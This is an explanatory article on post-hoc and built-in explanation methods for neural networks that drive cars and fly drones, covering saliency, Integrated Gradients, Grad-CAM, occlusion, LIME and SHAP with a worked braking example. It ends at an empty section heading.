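# Post-hoc and built-in explanations for learned perception and control in autonomous vehicles and drones

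## What counts as explaining a learned driving or flying system?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, drone or other machine that travels without a person continuously steering it. Many now rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from thousands to billions of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score in simulation. No engineer chooses the weights, and reading them does not tell anyone why a car braked. Explainability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out why such systems act as they do.

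Engineers explain a learned driving or flying system in two ways. They can analyse a finished network, for instance by changing the input and recording how the output changes, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Or they can build the network so that its decisions pass through a part that a person can read, such as a few neurons or a list of named properties of the scene. Reading that part gives a built-in explanation.

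Testing alone does not settle whether a learned driving or flying system is safe. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, a survey of camera-based driving networks, that nobody can list, let alone test, every situation a car may meet. Training also optimises a proxy for the real aim. For example, a network that copies human steering is scored on how well it matches a recording, but on the road its own steering changes what the camera records next. An explanation gives engineers another way to check whether a good score depends on lane markings and other cars, or on something that merely coincided with braking in the data.

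### The driving stack and the model that replaces it

For more than two decades the usual design was a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes each stage. For example, when a pedestrian steps off a kerb, cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene, while satellite positioning and inertial sensors help to place the car on a map. The perception module turns the recordings into a list of objects, including the pedestrian, with their positions and speeds. The prediction module forecasts where the pedestrian will be over the next several seconds. The planner chooses a path that slows the car in time, and the control module converts that path into braking and steering.

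An engineer can inspect what each module in this chain passes to the next. If the car failed to brake, perhaps the pedestrian was missing from the object list, the forecast was wrong, or the planner picked a bad path despite a good forecast. The modules may themselves contain neural networks, so the engineer can't necessarily see how each one produces its output.

The interfaces between modules are also the design's weak points. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call them brittle, partly because engineers tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with planning. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a detector that passes on only a box and a class label, discarding context the planner could have used. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so one misread traffic light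 can lead to a wrong path and a collision.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that learns to go from sensor data to a path or to control commands. ALVINN, a 1989 system that Kapse describes, steered a vehicle from coarse camera and laser images using just 29 hidden neurons. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial turning point to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network; version 14 is about 30 times bigger again. Alpamayo, an open-source driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA, has on the order of 10 billion parameters. Developers commonly train such systems to imitate human drivers and then refine them by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that rewards safe and smooth driving but not inner workings that a person could follow.

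Guan and colleagues complain that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, since many systems described this way still contain recognisable intermediate stages. UniAD, for example, detects and tracks objects and forecasts their motion, but its designers organised all these stages around the final plan. Some cars combine an end-to-end model with a rule-based stack. NVIDIA runs the two side by side, and the car falls back on the rules when confidence in the network drops.

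A single network tends to lose the boundary between perceiving, reasoning and deciding. Zablocki and colleagues use those headings for what an explanation might be about: what the system has recognised, how it relates the recognised things to each other, and what action results. With an end-to-end network, it is often unclear which of these a given explanation addresses. For example, if a method highlights a pedestrian in the camera image, the same highlight could mean that the network has detected the pedestrian or that the pedestrian is why the car is braking.

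### What changes in a drone

A drone needs much the same functions but has far less power and payload capacity. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) reviews aircraft that weigh less than 50 grams and whose onboard electronics share roughly 100 to 200 milliwatts. Their payloads are under 15 grams, which rules out LiDAR, so most of them depend on a single camera. On the Crazyflie, a 27-gram research drone, a 4.4-gram AI board adds only about 1.5% to electronic power consumption but cuts the flight time from about 440 seconds to 340, mainly because of its mass.

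Racing drones are larger and carry a graphics processor, but they have little time for each decision. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 using one camera and an inertial sensor. Its system is modular, with one network that marks the racing gates in the image, an estimator that works out position and speed, and a control network with three layers of 64 neurons that issues motor commands 500 times a second. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), from the same university in Delft, moves towards the end-to-end design. One learned policy turns the marked gates into motor commands without a separate estimator, taking 1.3 milliseconds per decision.

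Nobody reads explanations at that rate. An explanation must be computed with whatever processing capacity flying leaves free, or after the drone has landed. Waiting may be less of a drawback for developers than it seems. Verraest and colleagues trained their model so that its hidden state can be decoded into a readable position, speed and attitude. When an estimate is off, developers can run the recorded flight through a corrected model and check the result without flying again.

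### Post-hoc or built-in, local or global

A network's weights and the operations on them describe it completely, but that description is useless to a reader. Zablocki and colleagues therefore treat explainability as a trade-off between interpretability, which is how well a person can understand the explanation, and completeness, which is how accurately it describes the network's inner workings. They also borrow a minimum standard from legal scholarship on AI. An explanation should answer at least one of these questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing one of those factors have changed the decision, and why did two similar cases lead to different decisions?

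The survey's main division is between post-hoc explanation and explanation by design. Post-hoc methods leave the network unchanged, so they don't reduce its driving performance, while a readable design constrains what the network can learn. Explanations of either kind can also be local or global. The network is a function f that turns an input x, such as a camera image, into an output y = f(x). A local explanation concerns a single x (why did the car brake at this moment?), while a global explanation concerns f as a whole (what generally makes this network brake?). A saliency map, an image that marks how much each region of the input counted towards an output, is local. Global explanations of driving networks were rare when the survey appeared. Its table of post-hoc work on driving lists one study of what a network represents in general and none that translate a driving network into a simpler,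 readable model.

Some systems combine post-hoc and built-in explanations. Sauer and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, trained a network to predict named driving quantities such as "red light" and "hazard stop", then ran a post-hoc saliency method on each one. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added CW-Net, a layer of named concepts, to an already trained planner. For hybrids like these, whether the decision passes through the readable part matters more than when that part was added.

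### Faithful and plausible

Explanations of either kind can be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. They were writing about language software, but the distinction applies directly to driving and flying systems. An explanation can have one property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who weighs a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

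*Explaining vision-based driving models*, a talk by Zablocki (2025), recounts an experiment by Zemni and colleagues with a network that classifies street scenes by whether the car can turn right. Obstacles on both sides of the road influence the network's output. A driver asked why the car can't turn right would probably say that something on the right is in the way, but that explanation would be at best half true of this classifier. A saliency map that marked only the cars on the right would look sensible but would hide the classifier's faulty reliance on obstacles on the left.

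None of the 20 people who studied the classifier without explanations discovered the flaw. In a second group of 20, who also saw slightly edited scenes that flipped the classifier's answer, 65% discovered it. The second group also predicted the classifier's answers on new scenes more accurately, at 70% compared with 52% for the first group.

The detection figure is informative because the experimenters knew what there was to find. People's performance on their own work when they have an explanation is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over a text that marks random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, but the maps would not show how the model reached its answer.

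Building an explanation into a system does not seem to guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Zablocki and colleagues wrote in a 2021 survey that explanations of transparent systems are faithful by design, but Jacovi and Goldberg had already called inherent interpretability a claim that somebody still has to verify. They pointed to attention weights, the numbers by which some networks weight parts of their input, which researchers had treated as explanations until experiments cast doubt on them. A designer's label on a neuron needs the same check, because the trained weights determine whether the rest of the network uses that neuron as the label suggests. Zablocki's 2025 talk is also more cautious than the survey. Its closing table rates driving models that explain themselves in words as highly interpretable but not faithful.

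Strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs. Even this is hard to measure. Researchers rely on indirect tests whose results can differ between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

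### Who is asking

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on who will act on it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) offers no ready-made definition of an explainable autonomous system because, it says, no easily reusable one exists. It advises developers to work out the requirements with the people concerned. Zablocki and colleagues put those people into three broad groups: users and citizens; designers and certifiers; and courts, regulators and insurers. A slightly finer division shows how different their questions are.

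| Who asks | Typical question | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does it fail in scenes like this one, and what would fix it? | During development and after failures |
| Safety driver or drone operator | What is it about to do, and must I take over? | Seconds before the manoeuvre |
| Passenger | Why are we stopping? | Just before or during the manoeuvre |
| Crash investigator | What did the system detect, and what made it act as it did? | After the event |
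| Regulator | Under what conditions does this vehicle model behave safely, and how does anyone know? | Before approval and after incidents |

Developers can use a rough explanation because they can check it. If a saliency map suggests that a network relies on the edge of the road, they can collect scenes without a visible edge and test whether it does. A safety driver has no time for such checks. Professional test crews used to do this job, but Nebot and Berrio Perez describe cars already on sale that carry out the whole driving task while the owner watches and stands ready to intervene. An explanation that arrives after the manoeuvre is too late to help such an owner.

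Passengers and investigators want nearly opposite things from an explanation. User studies in Zablocki and colleagues' survey found that explanations build more trust when they come before the vehicle acts, and that too much information can make passengers anxious. One study found that trust may fall when a vehicle expresses uncertainty, which gives a manufacturer a reason to omit it. An investigator needs to see that uncertainty, along with logs and every available detail of the few relevant seconds, because liability may depend on them.

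Regulators are mostly interested in global explanations. One crash may start an inquiry, but approval covers every vehicle of the model in all the conditions it will meet. Drones raise the same difficulty. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) warns that opaque networks make a drone's behaviour hard to predict and its safety hard to certify. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes explainability during development and after operations from explainability during operation.

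### A braking function small enough to check by hand

With a full-size driving network, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. A toy case avoids this. Let a be the evidence that there is a pedestrian ahead and b the evidence that there is a crosswalk, each running from 0 (none) to 1 (certain). The output is the braking command, where 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking:

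f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

The function f adds up the evidence and caps the result at 1. In a scene with a clearly visible pedestrian on a clearly visible crosswalk, a = 1 and b = 1. The sum is 2, so the cap reduces it to 1 and the car brakes fully. Either cue alone would have been enough, since f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are also 1. With neither cue, f(0, 0) = 0 and the car drives on. A local explanation of the braking in this scene has to state how much the pedestrian and the crosswalk each contributed.

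## How do gradient-based methods explain what a network saw?

Gradient-based methods use derivatives, which are also needed to train a network. Training software runs the network forwards to get an output, then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the result. Extending this backward pass to the input gives a derivative for every pixel. A saliency map can show these derivatives directly or combine them with other quantities to correct their defects.

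### The plain gradient

For a network F and an input x, the plain gradient gives pixel i the score

∂F(x)/∂x_i

Gradient-based methods score each pixel by the rate at which the network's output changes as the pixel gets brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these scores to mark the areas of a photograph that mattered to an image classifier's decision.

The sign of a score matters too. *Immersive Explainability* (2025) took the derivative of a mobile robot's forward speed with respect to each LiDAR distance reading. A positive score means the robot would go faster if that reading were longer, as one would expect for an obstacle ahead. A negative score means it would go faster if the reading were shorter.

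The braking function f(a, b) = min(1, a + b) shows where the plain gradient fails. While a + b is below 1, both derivatives are 1. Above 1, the output is capped at 1, so both derivatives are 0. With the pedestrian and the crosswalk in plain view, a = 1 and b = 1, so each cue scores 0 and the map is blank, although the car is braking as hard as it can. The zeros correctly show that a slightly fainter pedestrian would not change the braking, but they don't show what the car braked for.

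Engineers call this saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate it with a one-input version of the same function. They conclude that the plain gradient violates sensitivity, their requirement that a feature get a non-zero score if two inputs differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

### SmoothGrad

On real images, plain gradients also suffer from speckle. Neighbouring pixels on the same car door can get very different scores, because the derivatives of a large network fluctuate with tiny changes in the image. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to the image, computes the plain gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

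SG_i(x) = (1/n) × Σ_k ∂F(x + ε_k)/∂x_i

Each ε_k is fresh noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), maps were sharper when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Engineers can apply the same smoothing to other gradient-based methods.

Averaging does little to fix saturation. In the braking scene with σ = 0.2, a noisy copy falls below the cap only if the noise lowers a + b by more than 1, which happens in about one in 5,000 copies. Each cue therefore scores about 0.0002.

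The scene also illustrates an objection from *AdaptGrad* (2024), that SmoothGrad itself causes some of the speckle in its maps. Both cues are already at their maximum, so about three-quarters of the noisy copies push at least one of them above 1, where the evidence has no meaning. Noise can also push very bright pixels past their maximum. SmoothGrad still includes the network's derivatives at these impossible inputs in its average.

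### Integrated Gradients

The output of f is flat at (1, 1), but it must have risen somewhere between an empty road and the full scene. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects the gradient along the way. It takes a baseline x′, which is a reference input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input x. The score of feature i is

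IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps.

For the braking scene, the baseline is the empty road (0, 0). The path runs through the points (α, α), where f = min(1, 2α). Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each integral is 0.5. Each cue changes by 1 along the path, so the pedestrian and the crosswalk each score 0.5.

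The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This holds for any differentiable network, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, the whole change in output must be attributed to that feature. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they are built differently.

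More than one method has these properties. Suppose the path first raises the pedestrian evidence from 0 to 1, then raises the crosswalk evidence. The output reaches 1 on the first leg, so the pedestrian scores 1 and the crosswalk scores 0, and the scores still sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the same formula from several sets of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms are a good reason to choose the straight line, but they don't establish that the pedestrian and the crosswalk contributed equally to the car's braking.

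The choice of baseline matters even more. With the baseline (0, 1), a road with a crosswalk but no pedestrian, the path runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and a + b never falls below 1. The pedestrian's derivative is 0 along this path, and the crosswalk evidence doesn't change, so both cues score 0. Completeness still holds, because the scores sum to f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0.

Both results are valid. The first compares the scene with an empty road, and the second compares it with a road where the car would have braked anyway. An Integrated Gradients map explains the difference between the network's output for the scene and its output for the baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret the map.

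Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. A black image is less neutral for a car, because it resembles an unlit road or a failed camera, and a planner will still output some path for it. The formula also multiplies each score by x_i − x′_i, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores 0, even if it belongs to a pedestrian in dark clothes whom the network has detected.

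Layer-wise relevance propagation deals with saturation in another way. It passes the output score back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until the score reaches the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues object that this breaks implementation invariance. They show two small networks that compute the same function but get different relevance scores for the same input. The scores differ because relevance propagation replaces derivatives with finite differences, which cannot in general be combined layer by layer using the chain rule. The objection matters most to someone explaining the car's behaviour and less to someone studying the inner computation, which may differ between the two networks.

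### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) scores image regions instead of single pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer, which are coarse but record responses to structures larger than single pixels.

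Let A^k be the k-th feature map, with Z cells, and let y be the score to explain. The method first gives each feature map a weight, the average derivative of the score over its cells:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with 0, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Finally, the method enlarges L to the size of the image. The weight α_k is a linear approximation of the rest of the network, as *Data-Driven Insights into Jet Turbulence* (2025) explains. It estimates how the score would change if every value in feature map k increased slightly.

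The result is smoother and more stable than a plain gradient, according to *LiteInception* (2026), which uses both to diagnose faults in light aircraft from sensor recordings. It is also coarser, and averaging over a whole feature map can blur small objects, which is a drawback for drones because they often photograph objects from far above. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of animal detection in aerial images, therefore uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM, two variants that skip the averaging and multiply gradients and feature maps cell by cell.

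Grad-CAM also lacks completeness, so a brighter map does not necessarily mean a larger contribution. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which deals with networks that label every pixel of a road scene, argues that this makes it hard to compare maps from different models. Grad-CAM does not solve the saturation problem either. If a cap like the one in the braking function comes after the last convolutional layer, every α_k is 0 in a saturated scene and the map is blank again.

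### Boxes, steering angles and paths

All these methods need a single number to differentiate. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class. Driving networks often have no obvious choice, and the number chosen determines what the map explains.

An object detector outputs many boxes, each with a class score and coordinates. A single map for the class "pedestrian" would blend all the pedestrians in the image together. *ODAM* (2023) makes a separate map for each detected object and each predicted attribute, so an engineer can study why the detector assigned the label "pedestrian" separately from why it put the left edge of the box where it did.

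A steering angle is already a single number, but zero means "straight ahead", not "no evidence". Cues that pull left can cancel out cues that pull right, so the map should keep the sign of each score. Standard Grad-CAM discards negative values. If positive angles mean left, its map shows only what pushes the car to the left, and the engineer has to flip the sign of the output to see what pushes it to the right.

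A planner's path is harder to reduce to one number. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that turn six camera images into a series of future positions. It replaces the class score with the distance between the original path and the path the planner chooses for an altered image. This works well for methods that alter the image, but a plain gradient of the squared distance is useless because, at the original image, the distance is at its minimum of 0 and so every derivative is also 0.

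A gradient method can explain a specific output, such as the car's sideways position three seconds ahead or its speed at that point. These may depend on different parts of the scene. For a planner that scores several candidate paths, the method can explain either the score of the chosen path or its lead over the runner-up. The lead is closer to what people usually mean when they ask why the car went left instead of right.

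A planner's inputs may also have different units, such as metres for distance and metres per second for speed, so their gradients are not comparable. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) calibrates each of six types of gradient against its typical size, taken as the 75th percentile over 100 batches of training data.

### PilotNet and VisualBackProp

NVIDIA wanted saliency maps for a steering network well before most of this work. Its PilotNet learned from recordings of human drivers to turn one front-camera image into a steering command, 1/r, where r is the turning radius. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version that outputs a path instead of a steering command.

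Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) designed *VisualBackProp*, which needs less computation than a forward pass and was fast enough to run in the test car. They report maps similar to those of relevance propagation at about ten times the speed. Despite its name, VisualBackProp doesn't use gradients. It averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer to get one grid per layer. It then enlarges the deepest grid to the size of the one before it, using fixed weights of 1, and multiplies the two cell by cell, so that a region stays bright only if both layers respond there. It repeats this until it reaches the image.

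The resulting maps looked sensible. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), they highlight lane lines and the bottoms of cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a road without markings, they highlight the parked cars along the edge instead.

VisualBackProp builds its maps from the convolutional layers, without using the steering command or the fully connected layers that compute it. The maps therefore show where the convolutional layers respond strongly, but linking those places to steering requires separate evidence. The NVIDIA team tested this link on 200 images. They marked all pixels above a saliency threshold and widened the marked regions by 30 pixels. They then shifted either these regions, the remaining background or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in the steering command.

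Shifting the salient regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the salient regions contain most of what PilotNet uses to steer, but weaker evidence that the map identifies the right objects within them. The team doesn't report how much of the image the widened regions covered or the effect of shifting other regions of the same size. Cutting out and moving parts of a photograph also produces scenes unlike any in the training data.

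### Gradient maps on cars and drones in 2025 and 2026

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) adapted PilotNet from American roads to Australian ones, where traffic keeps left. They trained one network on US recordings and another on mirror images of them, then fine-tuned a copy of each on 30,000 frames from Australian highways. They used Integrated Gradients on a random subset of test images to measure how much of the saliency fell to the left of the lane, inside it and to the right.

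The US network had 25.3% of its saliency on the left and the mirrored network had 74.97%. The mirrored network steered worst of the four, with a mean squared error of 930.03, even though a strong focus on the left seems suited to Australian roads. After further training on Australian roads, its error fell to 3.51, the lowest of all, and its share of saliency on the left fell to 53.35%. Even then, its predicted angles rose by only 0.44 degrees for each degree of actual steering.

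Picking a network by its saliency alone might well have meant picking the worst one. Mehraban and colleagues suggest that the mirrored network overcompensated, perhaps by relying on features such as reversed signs, but they needed the steering errors to tell an excessive share of saliency from an appropriate one. They also masked out the sky, trees and other surroundings before computing the shares, although all four networks had some saliency there. The mask makes the lane regions easier to compare, but it hides any reliance on the background, which engineers use saliency maps to find, among other things.

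Researchers have also applied gradient maps to much larger driving models. *TuringPAI* (2026), by the Foundation Model Team of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a driving model with a backbone of 0.65 billion parameters that plans six seconds ahead from seven cameras. XPeng plans to install it in its production cars. The team computed Integrated Gradients for the planned path with and without compression of the visual information that reaches the language model, to check whether important cues survived.

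In a daytime left turn, the saliency maps for both versions highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. The compressed version tended to have less saliency on sky, buildings and vegetation. XPeng shows seven scenes and calls the comparison qualitative. Its driving tests provide stronger evidence. Average path errors stayed within 1.2% of the uncompressed model's, and the share of frames with a simulated collision failure rose only from 0.258% to 0.263%. The maps suggest a plausible reason for these results but are not a test of it.

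Song and Hwang (2026), in *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets*, made separate Grad-CAM maps for a driving model's plan, its detected objects, its motion forecasts and its road map. Separate maps make a highlighted pedestrian less ambiguous, because an engineer can check whether the highlight appears for the plan or only for detection. Song and Hwang used the maps to illustrate a new pretraining method, and a small model's maps highlight vehicles and pedestrians. Pretraining cut that model's collision rate from 0.51% to 0.19% but raised a larger model's rate from 0.31% to 0.40%. The paper presents maps for both models but gives no numerical score for them, so it is unclear whether an engineer could have predicted the increase from the maps.

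*CMRL* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to a drone policy that avoids obstacles using depth images. The policy's maps respond more strongly to small and distant obstacles than those of a rival policy, which is consistent with its better navigation results. *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) takes heat maps from the inner layers of a policy that flies between trees with one camera, at a target speed of 10 metres per second. The maps mark the edges of nearby trunks and the gaps between them, and the study treats this as confirmation that the policy learned useful visual features. The flights are better evidence for that conclusion than the maps, because the study does not report moving or hiding the marked regions to see whether the drone would change course.

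In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) scored the maps that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produce for traffic-sign classifiers, mainly to compare pruned networks with unpruned ones. They warn that gradient-based methods are sensitive to their settings and often fail sanity checks, which test whether a map depends on the trained network.

### What a map costs and what it leaves out

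A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Grad-CAM takes about the same, and its backward pass can stop at the last convolutional layer. SmoothGrad needs a pair of passes for each noisy copy, and Integrated Gradients needs a pair for each step. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Engineers can check the accuracy of this approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′).

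Integrated Gradients is practical for a developer working with recorded data but slow for use in a moving car. XPeng's model plans 12 times a second, which leaves 83.3 milliseconds per plan, and its vision-language part alone takes 69.8 milliseconds on the car's chip. Fifty steps of Integrated Gradients, run in sequence, would take about 3.5 seconds for the forward passes alone. Methods that alter the image can be far slower. Those that Yang and colleagues tested took from about 3 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes per sample. They name gradient-based methods as a possible way to monitor a planner in real time.

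*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) notes that saliency maps show where a driving model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. Computing the maps faster does not remove this limitation. PilotNet's map once highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the NVIDIA team knew, had never appeared in its training data. The highlight would look the same whether the network had recognised a vehicle or responded to an edge that happened to mark the side of the road.

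Saliency maps also don't show how the network combined what it saw. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between features or the logic that the network applies to them. In the braking example, min(1, a + b) could be replaced with the average (a + b)/2 or the product a × b. All three functions give 0 on the empty road and 1 in the full scene, and from the baseline (0, 0) Integrated Gradients gives each cue 0.5 in every case. But when there is a pedestrian and no crosswalk, the car brakes fully with the original function, at half strength with the average, and not at all with the product.

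## How do perturbation-based methods explain a decision?

The quickest way to tell those three braking functions apart is to hide the crosswalk and see whether the car still brakes. Perturbation-based methods test real networks the same way, by changing part of the input, running the network again and recording how the output changes. Most need neither gradients nor access to the weights, so an engineer can use them on a supplier's detector that can be run but not inspected. The methods differ mainly in which parts of the input they hide together and what they replace those parts with.

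### Occlusion

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and monitored a classifier's output at each position. The score of region i is the drop in output when the square covers it:

O_i(x) = F(x) − F(x with region i hidden)

In the braking scene, the car still brakes when only the pedestrian is hidden (f(0, 1) = 1) or only the crosswalk is hidden (f(1, 0) = 1), so occlusion gives both cues a score of 0. But when both are hidden, the car drives on (f(0, 0) = 0).

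Occlusion fails here because it hides each cue while the other is still visible, and either one is enough for full braking. Such redundancy is common on roads. At a red light, a camera image may show two or three signal heads, a stop line and the brake lights of the car ahead, and hiding any one of them may change nothing. Testing larger groups quickly requires more computation, since an image divided into 50 regions has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

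The opposite error occurs when the network needs both cues. If the braking function were a × b, hiding either cue would stop the braking, so each would score 1. The scores would add up to 2 although the output only fell from 1 to 0, so occlusion scores can't be read as shares of the output. Still, occlusion distinguishes the three functions that Integrated Gradients could not, because each cue scores 0 with the capped sum, 0.5 with the average and 1 with the product.

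### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The method hides many regions at once, in random combinations, and fits a simple model to the results.

For a camera image, the software first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the network on every copy. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which patches are visible in the copy z. Finally, the software looks for a linear model g(z′), with one weight per patch, that matches the network's outputs as closely as possible. It minimises

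Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original image, so copies closer to the original count more. The width σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. The explanation is the set of fitted weights, and Ω penalises complicated explanations, for instance by allowing only ten patches to have non-zero weights.

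The choice of σ can decide the result. If each of the four possible braking scenes enters the fit once, D² is the number of hidden cues, and g has a constant term and no complexity penalty, then the weight of each cue is 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)). This weight is about 0.5 for a very large σ, 0.27 for σ = 1, and only 0.02 for σ = 0.5. When σ is small, the scene with both cues hidden has little effect on the fit, and LIME makes nearly the same mistake as occlusion.

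If σ is so wide that all four scenes count equally, the fitted model predicts a braking command of 1.25 for the full scene, although the maximum is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the model fits and showing the result to the user.

### Shapley values and SHAP

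The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Here the features are the players and the network's output is the winnings. Imagine starting with everything hidden and revealing the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it appears, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

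F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i. f(S) is the output when only the features in S are visible. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S appear before feature i.

In the braking scene, the pedestrian appears first in half of the orders and raises the output from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 0) = 1. In the other half, the crosswalk is already visible, and adding the pedestrian leaves the output at 1. So

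φ_pedestrian = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

The crosswalk also scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change in braking. Neither score falls to zero, even though the cues are redundant, because the Shapley value includes the case where the other cue is absent.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a reason to prefer Shapley values. Among explanations that assign each feature one score and add the scores up, a class that includes LIME, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the network's output, measured from its value with no features known. A missing feature must score 0. If engineers change the network so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its score must not fall.

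Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values give each cue 0.5 for both the average and the product. An engineer can learn more from the individual outputs than from the Shapley values, since f(1, 0) = 1 shows that a pedestrian alone is enough to stop the car.

Exact Shapley values are out of reach for images. Fifty patches have more than 10^15 combinations, which would take over 700,000 years at 20 milliseconds each. SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values instead. One option is to draw random orders, reveal the features accordingly and average the credits. Kernel SHAP, which needs fewer runs for similar accuracy, uses a regression like LIME's but replaces the adjustable weighting with

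π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, m) × m × (M − m)]

where M is the number of features, m is the number visible and C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m features from M. The weight is infinite when everything is visible or everything is hidden, which forces the fitted model to match the network in both cases. For the braking scene, this fixes the fit at 1 with both cues and 0 with neither, so each cue gets 0.5 and there is no σ to choose.

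SHAP still requires a definition of "hidden". In principle, f(S) is the network's average output over all inputs that share the visible features, but software often replaces the hidden features with values from other examples, as if the features were independent. Features of a road scene are not independent, so the resulting image may be unrealistic, with a pedestrian's legs below a patch of sky, for example.

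### RISE and D-RISE

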